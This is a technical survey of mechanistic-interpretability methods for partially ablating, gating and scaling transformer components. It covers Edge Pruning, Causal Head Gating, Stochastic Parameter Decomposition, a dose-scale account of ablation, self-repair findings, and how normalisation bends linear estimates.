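Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put one such gate on each attention head in the encoder of a translation model, the part that reads the source sentence. Almost every gate ended fully open or fully closed, although the penalty rewarded only closing. They attribute this to the noise, which discourages middle values. In an English–Russian model, closing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the BLEU score, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, by only 0.15. But they fine-tuned the encoder's weights while the gates closed, so the remaining ten heads could take over some of the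 work, and the original encoder may have relied on more than ten.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, used hard-concrete gates to search for circuits with the model's weights frozen. They gated the connections between components, so a head's output could reach some later components and not others. As a gate closes, it replaces the activation with the one from a corrupted run:

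input from component j = z · (clean activation of j) + (1 − z) · (corrupted activation of j)

The gate applies the general formula h' = r + s(h − r), where r is the partner's activation and s is the gate z, so a gate of 0.5 performs half a counterfactual patch. After training, every gate above a threshold is set to 1 and the rest to 0, so the final circuit contains no partial connections. The threshold is chosen so that the share of connections kept equals the average gate value.

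The results support searching over all connections together. On IOI, Bhaskar and colleagues compared circuits that kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's connections. The KL divergence from the full model's predictions was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, the joint search, 0.92 for a search that removes connections one at a time, and 3.47 for a method that ranks connections by a gradient estimate. However, when they repeated Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points, it found different circuits that were about equally good. For a typical pair of circuits, 50–70% of the connections that appeared in at least one appeared in both.

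### Two fits for every head

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) uses gates to classify attention heads by their role in a task. The method multiplies each head's output by its own gate, then fits the gates on ordinary next-token prediction while the model's weights stay frozen. It doesn't require paired prompts, so it also works on open-ended text such as worked solutions to maths problems. Because each head adds only one number to learn, fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

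The loss has two terms:

loss = −Σ log P(target text | prompt, gates) − λ Σ log(G / (1 − G))

The first sum runs over the examples in the dataset and the second over the heads, where G is a head's gate. The quantity log(G / (1 − G)) is zero when the gate is half open, positive when it is more open and negative when it is more closed. The second sum therefore pushes gates open if λ is positive and closed if λ is negative. Nam and colleagues clip the quantity so that it can't outweigh the prediction term.

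The prediction term opens the gates of heads that help with the task and closes the gates of heads that get in the way. If a head has no effect on the task, this term exerts no pull on its gate, which can end up anywhere. A gate near 1 could then mean that the model needs the head, or only that nothing moved the gate. To separate these cases, they fit the gates in three stages:

1. They fit the gates with λ = 0.
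2. Starting from the result, they fit them again with λ > 0, which nudges every gate open. They call these gates G+.
3. Starting from the same result as in stage 2, they fit them with λ < 0, which nudges every gate closed. They call these gates G−.

The nudge is weak, so a gate should give way only if the prediction term doesn't resist. The shared start makes it more likely that any difference between G+ and G− comes from the nudge and not from two searches that found different solutions. Each head then gets three scores:

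facilitating = G−

interfering = 1 − G+

irrelevant = G+ × (1 − G−)

The gate values below are invented.

| Head | G+ | G− | Facilitating | Interfering | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

Head A stays open even when the loss favours closing it, so the task needs it. Head B stays closed even when the loss favours opening it, so it does harm. Head C goes wherever the nudge sends it. (The paper's table gives this formula for irrelevance, but its running text has G− × (1 − G+). That is the facilitating score multiplied by the interfering score and would be only 0.001 for head C, so the table must be right.)

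A gate can also settle between 0 and 1. If it ends at 0.5 in both fits, the head scores 0.5 for facilitating, 0.5 for interfering and 0.25 for irrelevant. These scores could mean that the head does some good and some harm, or that the model performs the task best with the head at half strength.

The gates move each head's output towards zero. As with zero ablation, a head can therefore score as facilitating merely because later components depend on its average output.

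### Results in Llama 3

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used datasets of syntax questions, commonsense questions and mathematics problems, with ten random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. The table gives the share of heads that scored at least 0.5.

| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% |
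| Commonsense | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% |

They suggest that mathematics uses more heads because it takes several steps of reasoning. The target text is also more varied. A worked solution contains English prose and LaTeX formatting, so some of the extra heads may have little to do with mathematics.

The scores were checked against full removal by ranking the heads by each score, then going down each ranking and comparing the model's predictions with those heads fully open and fully closed. All other gates stayed at their G+ values. Closing facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, closing irrelevant heads changed little, and closing interfering heads made the correct text more probable until no such heads were left. The soft gates were thus a usable guide to the effect of a hard ablation, but the check isn't independent because it used gates from the same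 fit that produced the scores.

The proportion of each type of head was similar across models, but the roles of individual heads depended heavily on the seed. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads scored at least 0.5 as facilitating or interfering in at least one seed, but few did so in all ten seeds. The table shows the range across the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten seeds | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all ten seeds | Interfering in at least one |
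|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

Suppose each fit for syntax marks about 26% of heads as facilitating. If every fit marked the same heads, the first two columns would both be 26%. If each fit picked its heads at random, about 95% of heads would be facilitating in at least one of ten seeds and practically none in all ten. The observed syntax figures are much closer to the random case. For mathematics, a larger share of heads is facilitating in all ten seeds.

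Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. An OR circuit would behave this way. Once the gates shut off one of its two inputs, the other becomes necessary, and which one is shut off first may depend on the random seed. The same head would then look facilitating in one fit and irrelevant in another.

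This explanation works less well for interference. On syntax, more than half of the heads interfered in at least one seed, but almost none in every seed. Some may do harm only in certain combinations, or the first fit may have happened to close the gate and the nudge was too weak to reopen it. In either case, a single fit can show that a head belongs to one set that suffices for the task, but not that the model normally relies on it.

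### A comparison with patching

Nam and colleagues also compared the gates with causal mediation analysis, here a form of counterfactual patching. In one set of tasks, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had to infer a rule, such as giving a word's opposite, from ten examples. The researchers corrupted the prompt by shuffling the examples' answers, then restored one head at a time from the clean run. In the other tasks, the model had to continue abstract patterns such as ABA. The researchers expected the heads they found by patching to have high facilitating scores.

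On average, these heads scored significantly higher than the rest in both sets of tasks. But the comparison was lenient, because it used each head's highest score from 10 fits for the word tasks and 20 for the patterns, and most heads score highly in some fit. Gating also picked out many heads that patching did not. Nam and colleagues also expected this, since they regard patching as precise but likely to miss heads, and gating as likely to include too many. If so, it makes sense to check the heads that gating picks out by patching them.

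### Separating two ways to pose a task

A prompt with ten examples of opposites makes two demands on the model. It has to work out what the task is, and it has to produce the right word. Ordinary gating can't tell which of these a facilitating head helps with. Nam and colleagues therefore posed the same tasks in another format, with a written instruction and a single example, and fitted one set of gates to both formats:

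contrastive loss = loss on the format to retain − loss on the format to forget

The optimiser lowers this loss by preserving the model's performance on one format and destroying it on the other. They fitted the gates on five word tasks at a time and tested them on a sixth. The results for turning singular nouns into plurals show how much the outcome can depend on the direction:

| Gates | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
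|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Retain examples, forget instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Retain instructions, forget examples | 0% | 21% |

In the second row, the gates disabled instruction following on a task they had never been fitted to, and left learning from examples almost intact. In the third row, accuracy also collapsed on the format that the gates should have retained. Accuracy on the retained format held up in four of the six tasks when that format was examples, and in three when it was instructions. These results support the paper's later, more cautious statement that separability depends on the task, rather than the abstract's claim that the two abilities "rely on separable mechanisms".

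The loss on the forgotten format also has no upper limit, so the optimiser can improve its objective by disrupting that format in any way, whether or not it closes the gates on the heads that normally interpret it.

### Removing a part by any amount

Causal head gating and Edge Pruning both assess a part mainly by the effect of removing it completely. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses a stricter standard, under which a part is unimportant on a given input only if the output stays the same no matter how much of the part is removed. The same must hold for every combination of unimportant parts.

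Their parts are pieces of the model's weights. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + ...

When W multiplies an activation x, subcomponent c adds (v_c · x) u_c to the result. Like a neuron, it computes a single number and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. Partial ablation multiplies the subcomponent's contribution by a mask m between 0 and 1, which is ordinary scaling with r = 0 and s = m.

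A small network predicts a causal importance g for each subcomponent on each input. This g is not the mask itself but the lowest value that the mask may take:

m = g + (1 − g)ρ, with ρ drawn at random between 0 and 1

Training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask between its gate value g and 1, so it can remove all of a subcomponent with g = 0, at most 5% of one with g = 0.95, and none of one with g = 1. It draws new masks at every step and penalises any change in the model's output, while a second penalty pushes every g towards 0. A gate value therefore stays low only if the output changes little under all the masks it allows. A third penalty keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

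Full removal can miss important parts that this stricter standard detects. In an invented example, parts A and B add +5 and −5 to the logit of the right answer. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only removes them together would find both unimportant. But removing A alone lowers the logit by 5, and removing half of A lowers it by 2.5, so the stricter standard counts both parts as important.

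In the second case, a neuron outputs 10, and the only later component that uses this output computes its distance from 5. That distance is 5 whether the neuron is intact or zeroed, so a test that only keeps or removes the neuron would find no effect. Halving the neuron's output changes the distance to 0.

The standard also covers removing a part and its backup together, so at least one of the two has to count as important. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a part can therefore be causally important even if self-repair preserves the output when only that part is removed.

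The method was tested on toy networks whose mechanisms were known in advance. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. The method found five subcomponents that pointed in the same directions as the network's five columns of weights and differed from them in length by less than 1% on average. Results for networks with several layers depended somewhat on the random seed.

### Adversarial masks in a language model

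In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor to this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 on average are important at any one token position. With so many subcomponents, random masks will rarely hit on the most harmful combination, so the method also uses gradient ascent to find masks within the allowed range that change the output as much as possible. It trains the decomposition to withstand both kinds of mask.

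They argue for such a demanding test using an example of a useless decomposition. For every training input, someone could invent a component that reproduces the model's output on that input, and label it unimportant on all other inputs. This decomposition would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works, but it would pass a test that fully removes all the unimportant components together. It would fail if the test also tries leaving some of those components in place, wholly or partly, because they would interfere with the output.

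Researchers can also combine explanations under this standard. If one set of parts explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, a model containing both sets should give the right output on both inputs.

The language model meets this standard only in part. The table shows its average prediction loss on new text, where lower is better.

| Masks | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
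| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 |
| Random partial removal, within the limits set by g | 2.84 |
| Full removal of every subcomponent with g = 0 | 2.94 |

If the unimportant subcomponents could be removed by any amount, the last two rows would match the second. Full removal raises the loss by almost twice as much as random partial removal does. These increases are substantial, since the original model had reached a loss of 2.84 after 27% of its training compute and 2.94 after 12%.

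Adversarial masks do much more damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore matter a great deal.

Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust, but not to every possible mask. An adversary can exploit slight interference from parts that are practically unused, and complete robustness could rule out decompositions that seem correct. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations researchers are likely to perform. This is sensible, but it replaces a strict definition of "unimportant" with one that depends on the planned use. They also propose replacing the largely binary importance values with a continuous scale, so researchers could choose between a short, rough description of the model's computation and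 a longer, more accurate one.

In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues also criticise earlier methods that learn a mask and then use it as the ablation itself. They predict that parts these methods remove would often turn out to matter if removed only partially. The criticism could extend to causal head gating, where an irrelevant head has a gate near 1 in one fit and near 0 in the other. Neither fit shows what happens at 0.5, or in other combinations with the remaining irrelevant heads. Bushnaq and colleagues did not test head gates, so this extension remains a prediction.

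### Why gates cannot amplify or reverse

All of these methods limit the strength to between 0 and 1. Louizos and colleagues capped the gate at 1 so that it would behave more like a switch than a scaling factor. The cap suits a search for parts to keep or remove, but it gives the same gate of 1 to a head that would help most at double strength and a head that works best unchanged.

The lower limit has a similar effect. Yu and colleagues got their best results by multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7. A gate trained for the same purpose would probably stop at 0. Causal head gating would then correctly label the head as interfering, but it would not show that reversing the head's output works better than removing it.

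## The case that every ablation is one point on a continuous scale

A gate or a scaling factor sets the fraction of an activation that the experimenter keeps. Ahmad and colleagues instead use a scale based on the difference between the activations of an input and its partner, and call a position on that scale the dose. They argue that zero, mean and resample ablation each apply a dose on this scale that the experimenter didn't choose and usually doesn't know.

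They also use the scale to explain self-repair. On their account, later components already oppose a component's signal in the intact model, in proportion to its size, so ablating that component reduces the opposition along with the signal, and the later components are not reacting to the loss.

### A scale made from two sentences

The scale requires a sentence x and a partner x′ that differs in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. It also requires an activation that is a single number, as a neuron's is. If a(x) and a(x′) are the activations on the two sentences, then:

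m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2

Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

The midpoint m is what the two activations have in common, and the contrast Δ is how they differ. Any number v that an experimenter might put in place of a(x) lies on the line through the two activations, so a single coordinate λ locates it:

v = m − (λ/2)Δ

Solving for λ gives the dose of any replacement:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

An untouched activation has a dose of +1, since v = a(x) makes the numerator equal to Δ. The midpoint has a dose of 0 and favours neither sentence. Substituting the partner's activation, which is an ordinary counterfactual patch, gives a dose of −1. Doses below −1 move the activation past the partner's, and doses above +1 exaggerate the original's difference from the partner. In the general formula h' = r + s(h − r), the dose λ equals s when r is the midpoint.

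Two invented sentence pairs show how much the dose can vary. In the first pair, a neuron outputs 3 for the sentence under study and 1 for its partner, so m = 2 and Δ = −2. In the second, it outputs 5 and 4, so m = 4.5 and Δ = −1. The table gives the dose for the sentence under study.

| Operation | Dose for 3 and 1 | Dose for 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Counterfactual patching | −1 | −1 |
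| Zero ablation | −2 | −9 |
| Mean ablation (3.25, the mean of all four) | +1.25 | −2.5 |
| Halving | −0.5 | −4 |
| Resampling 3, 1, 5 or 4 | +1, −1, +3 or +2 | −3, −7, +1 or −1 |

Zeroing moves the first activation by one and a half times the gap between the partners, and the second by five times the gap. Mean ablation raises an activation of 3 to 3.25, further from its partner's value of 1, so an operation meant to remove the signal slightly strengthens it. Resampling can leave the activation unchanged, replace it with its partner's value, or triple its distance from the midpoint.

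Halving applies the same factor to both sentences, but it stops short of the partner in one pair and goes far past it in the other. A fixed scaling factor is therefore continuous but not calibrated. By this measure, the learned factors of Stoehr and colleagues aren't calibrated either, though they are also continuous.

Real components show a similar spread. Zero ablation has a dose of 2m/Δ, which is neutral only if the midpoint is zero. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, but pairs with a small contrast can receive a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues measured mean-ablation doses as far from neutral as 5.1. For two Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, the median dose under mean ablation was almost exactly 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of pairs in one head and 8% in the other. The doses could therefore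 account for part of any difference between the two heads' ablation results.

### Self-repair before the dose scale

Researchers had documented self-repair for several years before this proposal. Wang and colleagues saw it in the IOI circuit, where "backup" heads became more active after they ablated the Name Mover Heads. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and, one layer at a time, replaced the layer's output with that layer's outputs on other prompts.

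For each layer, they compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

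They traced the difference to two changes downstream. After attention layer 18 was ablated, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. Late MLP layers also lowered the preferred answer's logit less than they normally do. For middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This model had been trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause of the backups.

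McGrath and colleagues call these effects approximately linear. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the direct effect to the compensation explained 92% of the variation. But each data point is a full ablation on a different prompt, so the fit shows that larger losses bring larger compensation without showing how compensation grows as the loss on a single prompt gradually increases.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. Their measure is:

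self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair, meaning the part of the loss that the rest of the model makes up, is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between words. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the right word's logit.

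Part of the repair came from what they call anti-erasure. In their example, an early component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N, which responds to P, subtracts 0.7x, leaving a net effect of 0.3x. Removing P also removes N's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, and the other 0.7x appears to have been repaired.

A few neurons often accounted for much of this self-repair. In over 40% of the cases tested in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the words examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear mechanism.

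### Why one deletion is not enough

A later component can compensate for an earlier one in different ways that look identical after a full ablation. In the made-up example below, an early component raises the right answer's logit by 4. The table shows how much a later component contributes to the same logit as the early component's contribution shrinks.

| Later component | Push intact (4) | Push halved (2) | Push removed (0) |
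|---|---|---|---|
| Counterforce in proportion to the push | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Counterforce that gives way all at once | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Backup that switches on | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The first and last rows follow toy models by McGrath and colleagues. In every row, removing the earlier component raises the later component's contribution by 4, which exactly cancels the loss. A researcher who records only this rise can't distinguish the three cases.

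Measuring the later component in the intact model would distinguish a backup from the two kinds of counterforce. Rushing and Nanda did this for single neurons and found that the strongest compensators usually had a negative effect in the intact model, which favours a counterforce. Distinguishing a proportional counterforce from an abrupt one requires a measurement at an intermediate strength, where the proportional one contributes −2 and the abrupt one −4.

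Rushing and Nanda also found evidence that some backup heads respond to a cue. When they gave the backup heads in the IOI circuit the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read, the backups began to copy names. They suggest that an earlier head may leave a signal that its task is done, and that a later head does the task if the signal is missing. The effect of such a cue could still be gradual. When they added a multiple of one GPT-2 Medium head's output to its own input, the head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added.

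### Measuring one component inside an altered model

Ahmad and colleagues vary the dose on an upstream component and measure how much a downstream component contributes at each dose. The model's task is to judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in its final detail. The measure is the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of those for the wrong verdict.

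They study MLP neurons and units that work the same way, such as a single channel of an attention head's output, and call them all directions. Each direction's activation is a single number, so every replacement for it lies on the dose scale.

They first looked for the core, the one or two directions in each model that support the verdict most strongly. Swapping the core's activations between the partners reduced the total verdict margin by 53–57% in all four models. They then ran a nested intervention on each downstream direction:

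1. They set the core to dose λ on the original statement. On the partner they set it to the mirror-image value, the same distance from the midpoint on the other side.
2. They recorded the downstream direction's activation on the partner in this altered model.
3. They ran the original statement again with the core still at dose λ, and replaced the downstream direction's activation with the recorded one.
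4. They subtracted the verdict margin after the replacement from the margin before it.

The result, E, is positive if the direction supports the right verdict at that dose and negative if the direction opposes that verdict. The core has the same dose in both runs of the original statement, so its own effect on the margin cancels out. E also includes the responses of even later components, which a direct effect leaves out.

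For doses between +1 and −1, they propose an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly the direction's contribution depends on the core. The intercept, own, is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral. True and false statements have separate intercepts but share a slope. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, whose support for the verdict grows as the core's signal weakens, while one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

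The strongest counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a neuron that lowers the logits of words for "false". For true statements, its line has an intercept of about −1.78 and a slope of −1.16. The table compares this line with the measured averages.

| Dose of the core | E on the line | E measured |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −2.94 | −2.86 |
| −1 (partner's value) | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| −3 | +1.71 | +2.93 |
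| −5 | +4.03 | +3.95 |
| −7 | +6.35 | +4.08 |

In the intact model, this neuron takes almost 3 logits away from the correct verdict on true statements, whose average margin is 6.7. As the core's signal fades, this effect shrinks and then reverses, and at extreme doses the neuron adds about 4 logits. An ablation study that measured only the rise could describe the neuron as a backup that compensates for the damaged core, although it was already strongly active.

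### Results in four models

The experiments used 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model, all of which the model judged correctly. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the averages at doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions at two new doses, +½ and −½. The last column shows how much of the variation in the averages at the new doses the lines explained. A value of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

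| Model | Downstream directions tested | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | R² at the new doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| All | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | n/a |

Of the 13 directions without a reliable slope, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. A reliable slope is one that differs significantly from zero, which does not mean that a line fits the data well.

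The R² values give most weight to the strongest directions and can hide failures. One of Mistral's larger counterweights had a reliable slope, but the line predicted its new averages no better than their mean. The fit also depends on having separate intercepts for true and false statements. With a single intercept, Mistral's R² falls from 0.65 to −0.41, which is worse than guessing the mean.

Effect sizes differ greatly between models. In a check on 50 pairs with the core at the partner's value, cancelling the strongest counterweight's contribution cut the remaining margin on true statements by about 30% in Gemma but less than 2% in Llama. A straight line can fit Llama's counterweights well even though the strongest of them hardly affects the answer.

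Two further checks suggest that the coupling exists before any intervention. The pretrained versions of the four models, before instruction training, showed the same kind of response in the same directions. The size of the slope also correlated with how well the core's output vector aligned with the weights through which the later direction reads the residual stream (rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82). This alignment can be computed without running the model, but it does not predict whether a direction will be a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates about as well with a direction's effect in the intact model as with its slope.

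Results with two cores fit a simple linear model less well. If a downstream direction responded to each core independently and in proportion, the effect of altering both would equal the sum of the separate effects. In Mistral, altering both had a larger effect than the sum at doses of −1 and −3. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when they alter only one core, the other still carries part of the signal. But in Gemma, the average responses at −1 were 0.34 and 0.13 for the cores altered separately and 0.43 for both together, slightly less than the sum.

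### The IOI heads

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is a stronger test in one respect, because Wang and colleagues chose its heads years earlier for other reasons. Ahmad and colleagues used two Name Mover Heads in layer 9 as the core and made each of 300 sentence pairs by swapping the two names. Ten of the circuit's heads are in layers 10 and 11, so a change to the core can affect them.

Seven of the ten heads followed the affine law, and all seven were counterweights. Wang and colleagues had labelled five of them backups. The steepest slope, −0.89, belongs to a Negative Name Mover Head known for suppressing words that the model is about to repeat. The next steepest is −0.13. None of the control heads, which are in layers that the core cannot affect, had a reliable slope.

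Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third, L11.h10 (head 10 in layer 11), is the second Negative Name Mover Head. Its contribution fell and then rose between doses +1 and −1, so a straight line explained only 41% of the variation.

They suggest that L11.h10 receives much of the core's signal through the other Negative Name Mover Head, L10.h7, which itself responds to the core. To test this, they treated L10.h7 as part of the core and set its dose along with the Name Movers'. L11.h10's response then became nearly straight, with an R² of 0.97, and its slope went from −0.07 to −0.27.

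This is good evidence for the route they propose, but it also narrows the law, because in an ordinary ablation L10.h7 can respond and the actual result is L11.h10's curve. If researchers must hold intermediate components fixed to get a straight line, the law describes one link in the chain and may not describe the component's whole response.

The IOI results depend somewhat on the analysis. Under the convention used for the true/false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes, but the lines predicted the new doses less well. Without the intact run at +1, two of the reachable heads no longer had reliable slopes, and a reliable slope appeared for one head that the core can't affect.

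### Where the scale runs out

Without a partner sentence, Δ and the dose of an ablation are undefined. Ablations therefore can't be calibrated this way on open-ended tasks, such as maths problems, where an input has no obvious partner.

The restriction to one-number activations is a more serious problem for the claim that every ablation is a dose. Suppose the made-up head described earlier outputs (4, 2) when the answer is Anne and (−4, 2) when it is Tom, where the second number signals that a name comes next. Zeroing the head gives (0, 0), which is not on the line through the two activations. For a later component that reads only the first number, zeroing is a neutral dose. For one that reads only the second, the contrast is 2 − 2 = 0, so the formula divides by zero, even though zeroing changes what that component reads from 2 to 0.

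Ahmad and colleagues address part of this in an appendix by showing that, under a linear model, each downstream reader has its own dose for a given change. This extends the mathematics to whole heads, but a head no longer has one position on one scale. The extension also does not cover side effects on information that the two sentences share, and those side effects distinguish zero from mean ablation in many of the cases described earlier.

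A dose also describes only one sentence of a pair. In the first worked pair, zeroing is a dose of −2 for the sentence with activation 3 and +2 for the sentence with activation 1. It moves the first sentence past its partner's activation and doubles the second sentence's own signal. Because both activations are now 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the sentences. Setting both activations to any other constant also erases the difference between them, whereas patching each sentence with the other's activation reverses it.

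This matters for predicting an ablation's effect from the affine law, because the nested experiments always give both sentences the same dose. The appendix includes, as part of a conjecture, a formula for unequal doses in which a direction's contribution depends on the average of the two doses. That average is 0 for every constant, so by this formula zeroing should leave a downstream direction with the same contribution in both worked pairs, even though the doses for the sentences under study are −2 and −9. The paper's main text instead applies the law to the single sentence's dose.

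Under the same formula, scaling looks better calibrated than it does in the table of doses. Halving both sentences gives doses of −0.5 and +1.5 in the first pair and −4 and +5 in the second, and both pairs average 0.5. Scaling by s always keeps a fraction s of the contrast. But it shifts the part common to both activations by varying amounts, and a non-linear network may respond strongly to that shift.

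### What the straight lines can establish

Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions in the true/false experiments because their output vectors raise or lower words such as "true", "false", "wrong" and "genuine". They chose them before running any doses, which limits the scope for picking favourable results. But the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to this non-random selection. A scan of Qwen found 6,310 directions with such vocabulary, and the study tested 22 of them, including controls that the core cannot reach. This method would miss components that compensate without writing recognisable words.

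The new doses of +½ and −½ lie between those used to fit the lines, so almost any smooth curve through the original points would predict them fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues tried two alternatives to the affine law. By a standard measure of squared error, joining the nearest measured points was about four times as accurate as the affine law, and a quadratic curve was about six times as accurate. The response therefore does curve, but so slightly that adding a quadratic term changes the slopes by only 0.6–2.5%. They accept that the test shows a smooth, roughly linear response but does not show that a line is the correct form.

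Averaging also weakens the case against switches, because each measured point is a mean over hundreds of statements. If a backup switched on abruptly on every statement, but at a different dose each time, with the thresholds spread evenly between +1 and −1, the average would still rise in a straight line. Response curves for individual statements would show whether the change is abrupt or gradual.

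A direction with a negative slope also doesn't necessarily oppose the verdict in the intact model. One counterweight in Mistral has an average intercept of +0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it supports the verdict by about 0.22 with the core intact and by more as the core weakens. It could equally be a backup that takes over gradually. There is good evidence that directions such as the Qwen neuron oppose the verdict in the intact model, because their contribution there is negative, but the label "counterweight" alone isn't enough to conclude this.

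According to Ahmad and colleagues, a component that has almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation would refute their account in that setting. They call this genuine gating and say their results do not rule it out elsewhere. In their main experiments they study one task and read the answer at a single word, and they leave open how the account applies to longer generated text.

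Most responses depart from the line beyond the partner's value. Only ten of the 68 directions with reliable slopes stayed on it past a dose of −1, six of them in Llama. The Qwen neuron's response first rose faster than the line and then levelled off. Zeroing a neuron whose two activations are large and similar, such as 5 and 4, gives a dose far into this region. The formula still assigns the ablation a dose, but the affine law no longer predicts its effect.

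## Does the effect grow in proportion to the strength?

The affine law of Ahmad and colleagues holds only over a limited range of doses. When the response is a straight line, one intact run and one ablation are enough to calculate the effect of halving, doubling or reversing a component. If the response bends, jumps or turns back, those two runs can give the wrong size, or even the wrong direction, for the effect at another strength. How much graded interventions add to ablation therefore depends on how common straight responses are.

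A straight response would also make most ablations unnecessary, since the slope at a single point would do, and slopes are cheap to compute.

### The slope at full strength

When a factor s scales a component's activation h, the slope of an output F with respect to s at s = 1 is gradient · h. The gradient lists how fast F changes with each entry of h, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. One backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust a model's weights, gives this slope for every component at once, whereas ablating GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time takes 144 runs per input.

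Michel, Levy and Neubig ranked attention heads by this slope in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019). They attached a mask variable to each head and scored the head by how steeply the loss changes when the mask equals 1. They took the absolute value of the slope on each input before averaging, so a head that helps on one input and hurts on another doesn't come out as unimportant.

Attribution patching extends the slope at s = 1 to s = 0, so its estimate of the effect of a full replacement is only reliable if the response is nearly linear between those points. When the replacement value is zero, the estimated change in F is −gradient · h.

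### How normalisation bends the response

Later components read a normalised copy of the residual stream, and this alone is enough to bend the response to scaling. Suppose a component writes a vector of length 3 along the direction that favours the right answer, and the rest of the stream has length 4 at right angles to it. If the component is scaled by s, the amount along the answer direction after normalisation is:

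output = 3s / √(9s² + 16)

The table compares this output with two straight-line estimates. One extends the slope at s = 1, which is 48/125 = 0.384. The other joins the outputs of the intact run and the full ablation.

| s | True output | Line from the slope at 1 | Line through 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.216 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.408 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.832 | 0.984 | 1.2 |
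| 3 | 0.914 | 1.368 | 1.8 |

Removing the component lowers the output by 0.6, but the slope predicts a drop of only 0.384. Extrapolating linearly from the ablation to amplification is also inaccurate, because it gives an output of 1.2 at double strength, and no entry of a vector with length 1 can exceed 1.

The size of the error depends on the component's share of the stream. If the component added 0.3 instead of 3, the slope would be 0.0744 and the true loss 0.0748. Gradient estimates should therefore be accurate for the many components that each add little, and least accurate for the few large ones, which researchers tend to care about.

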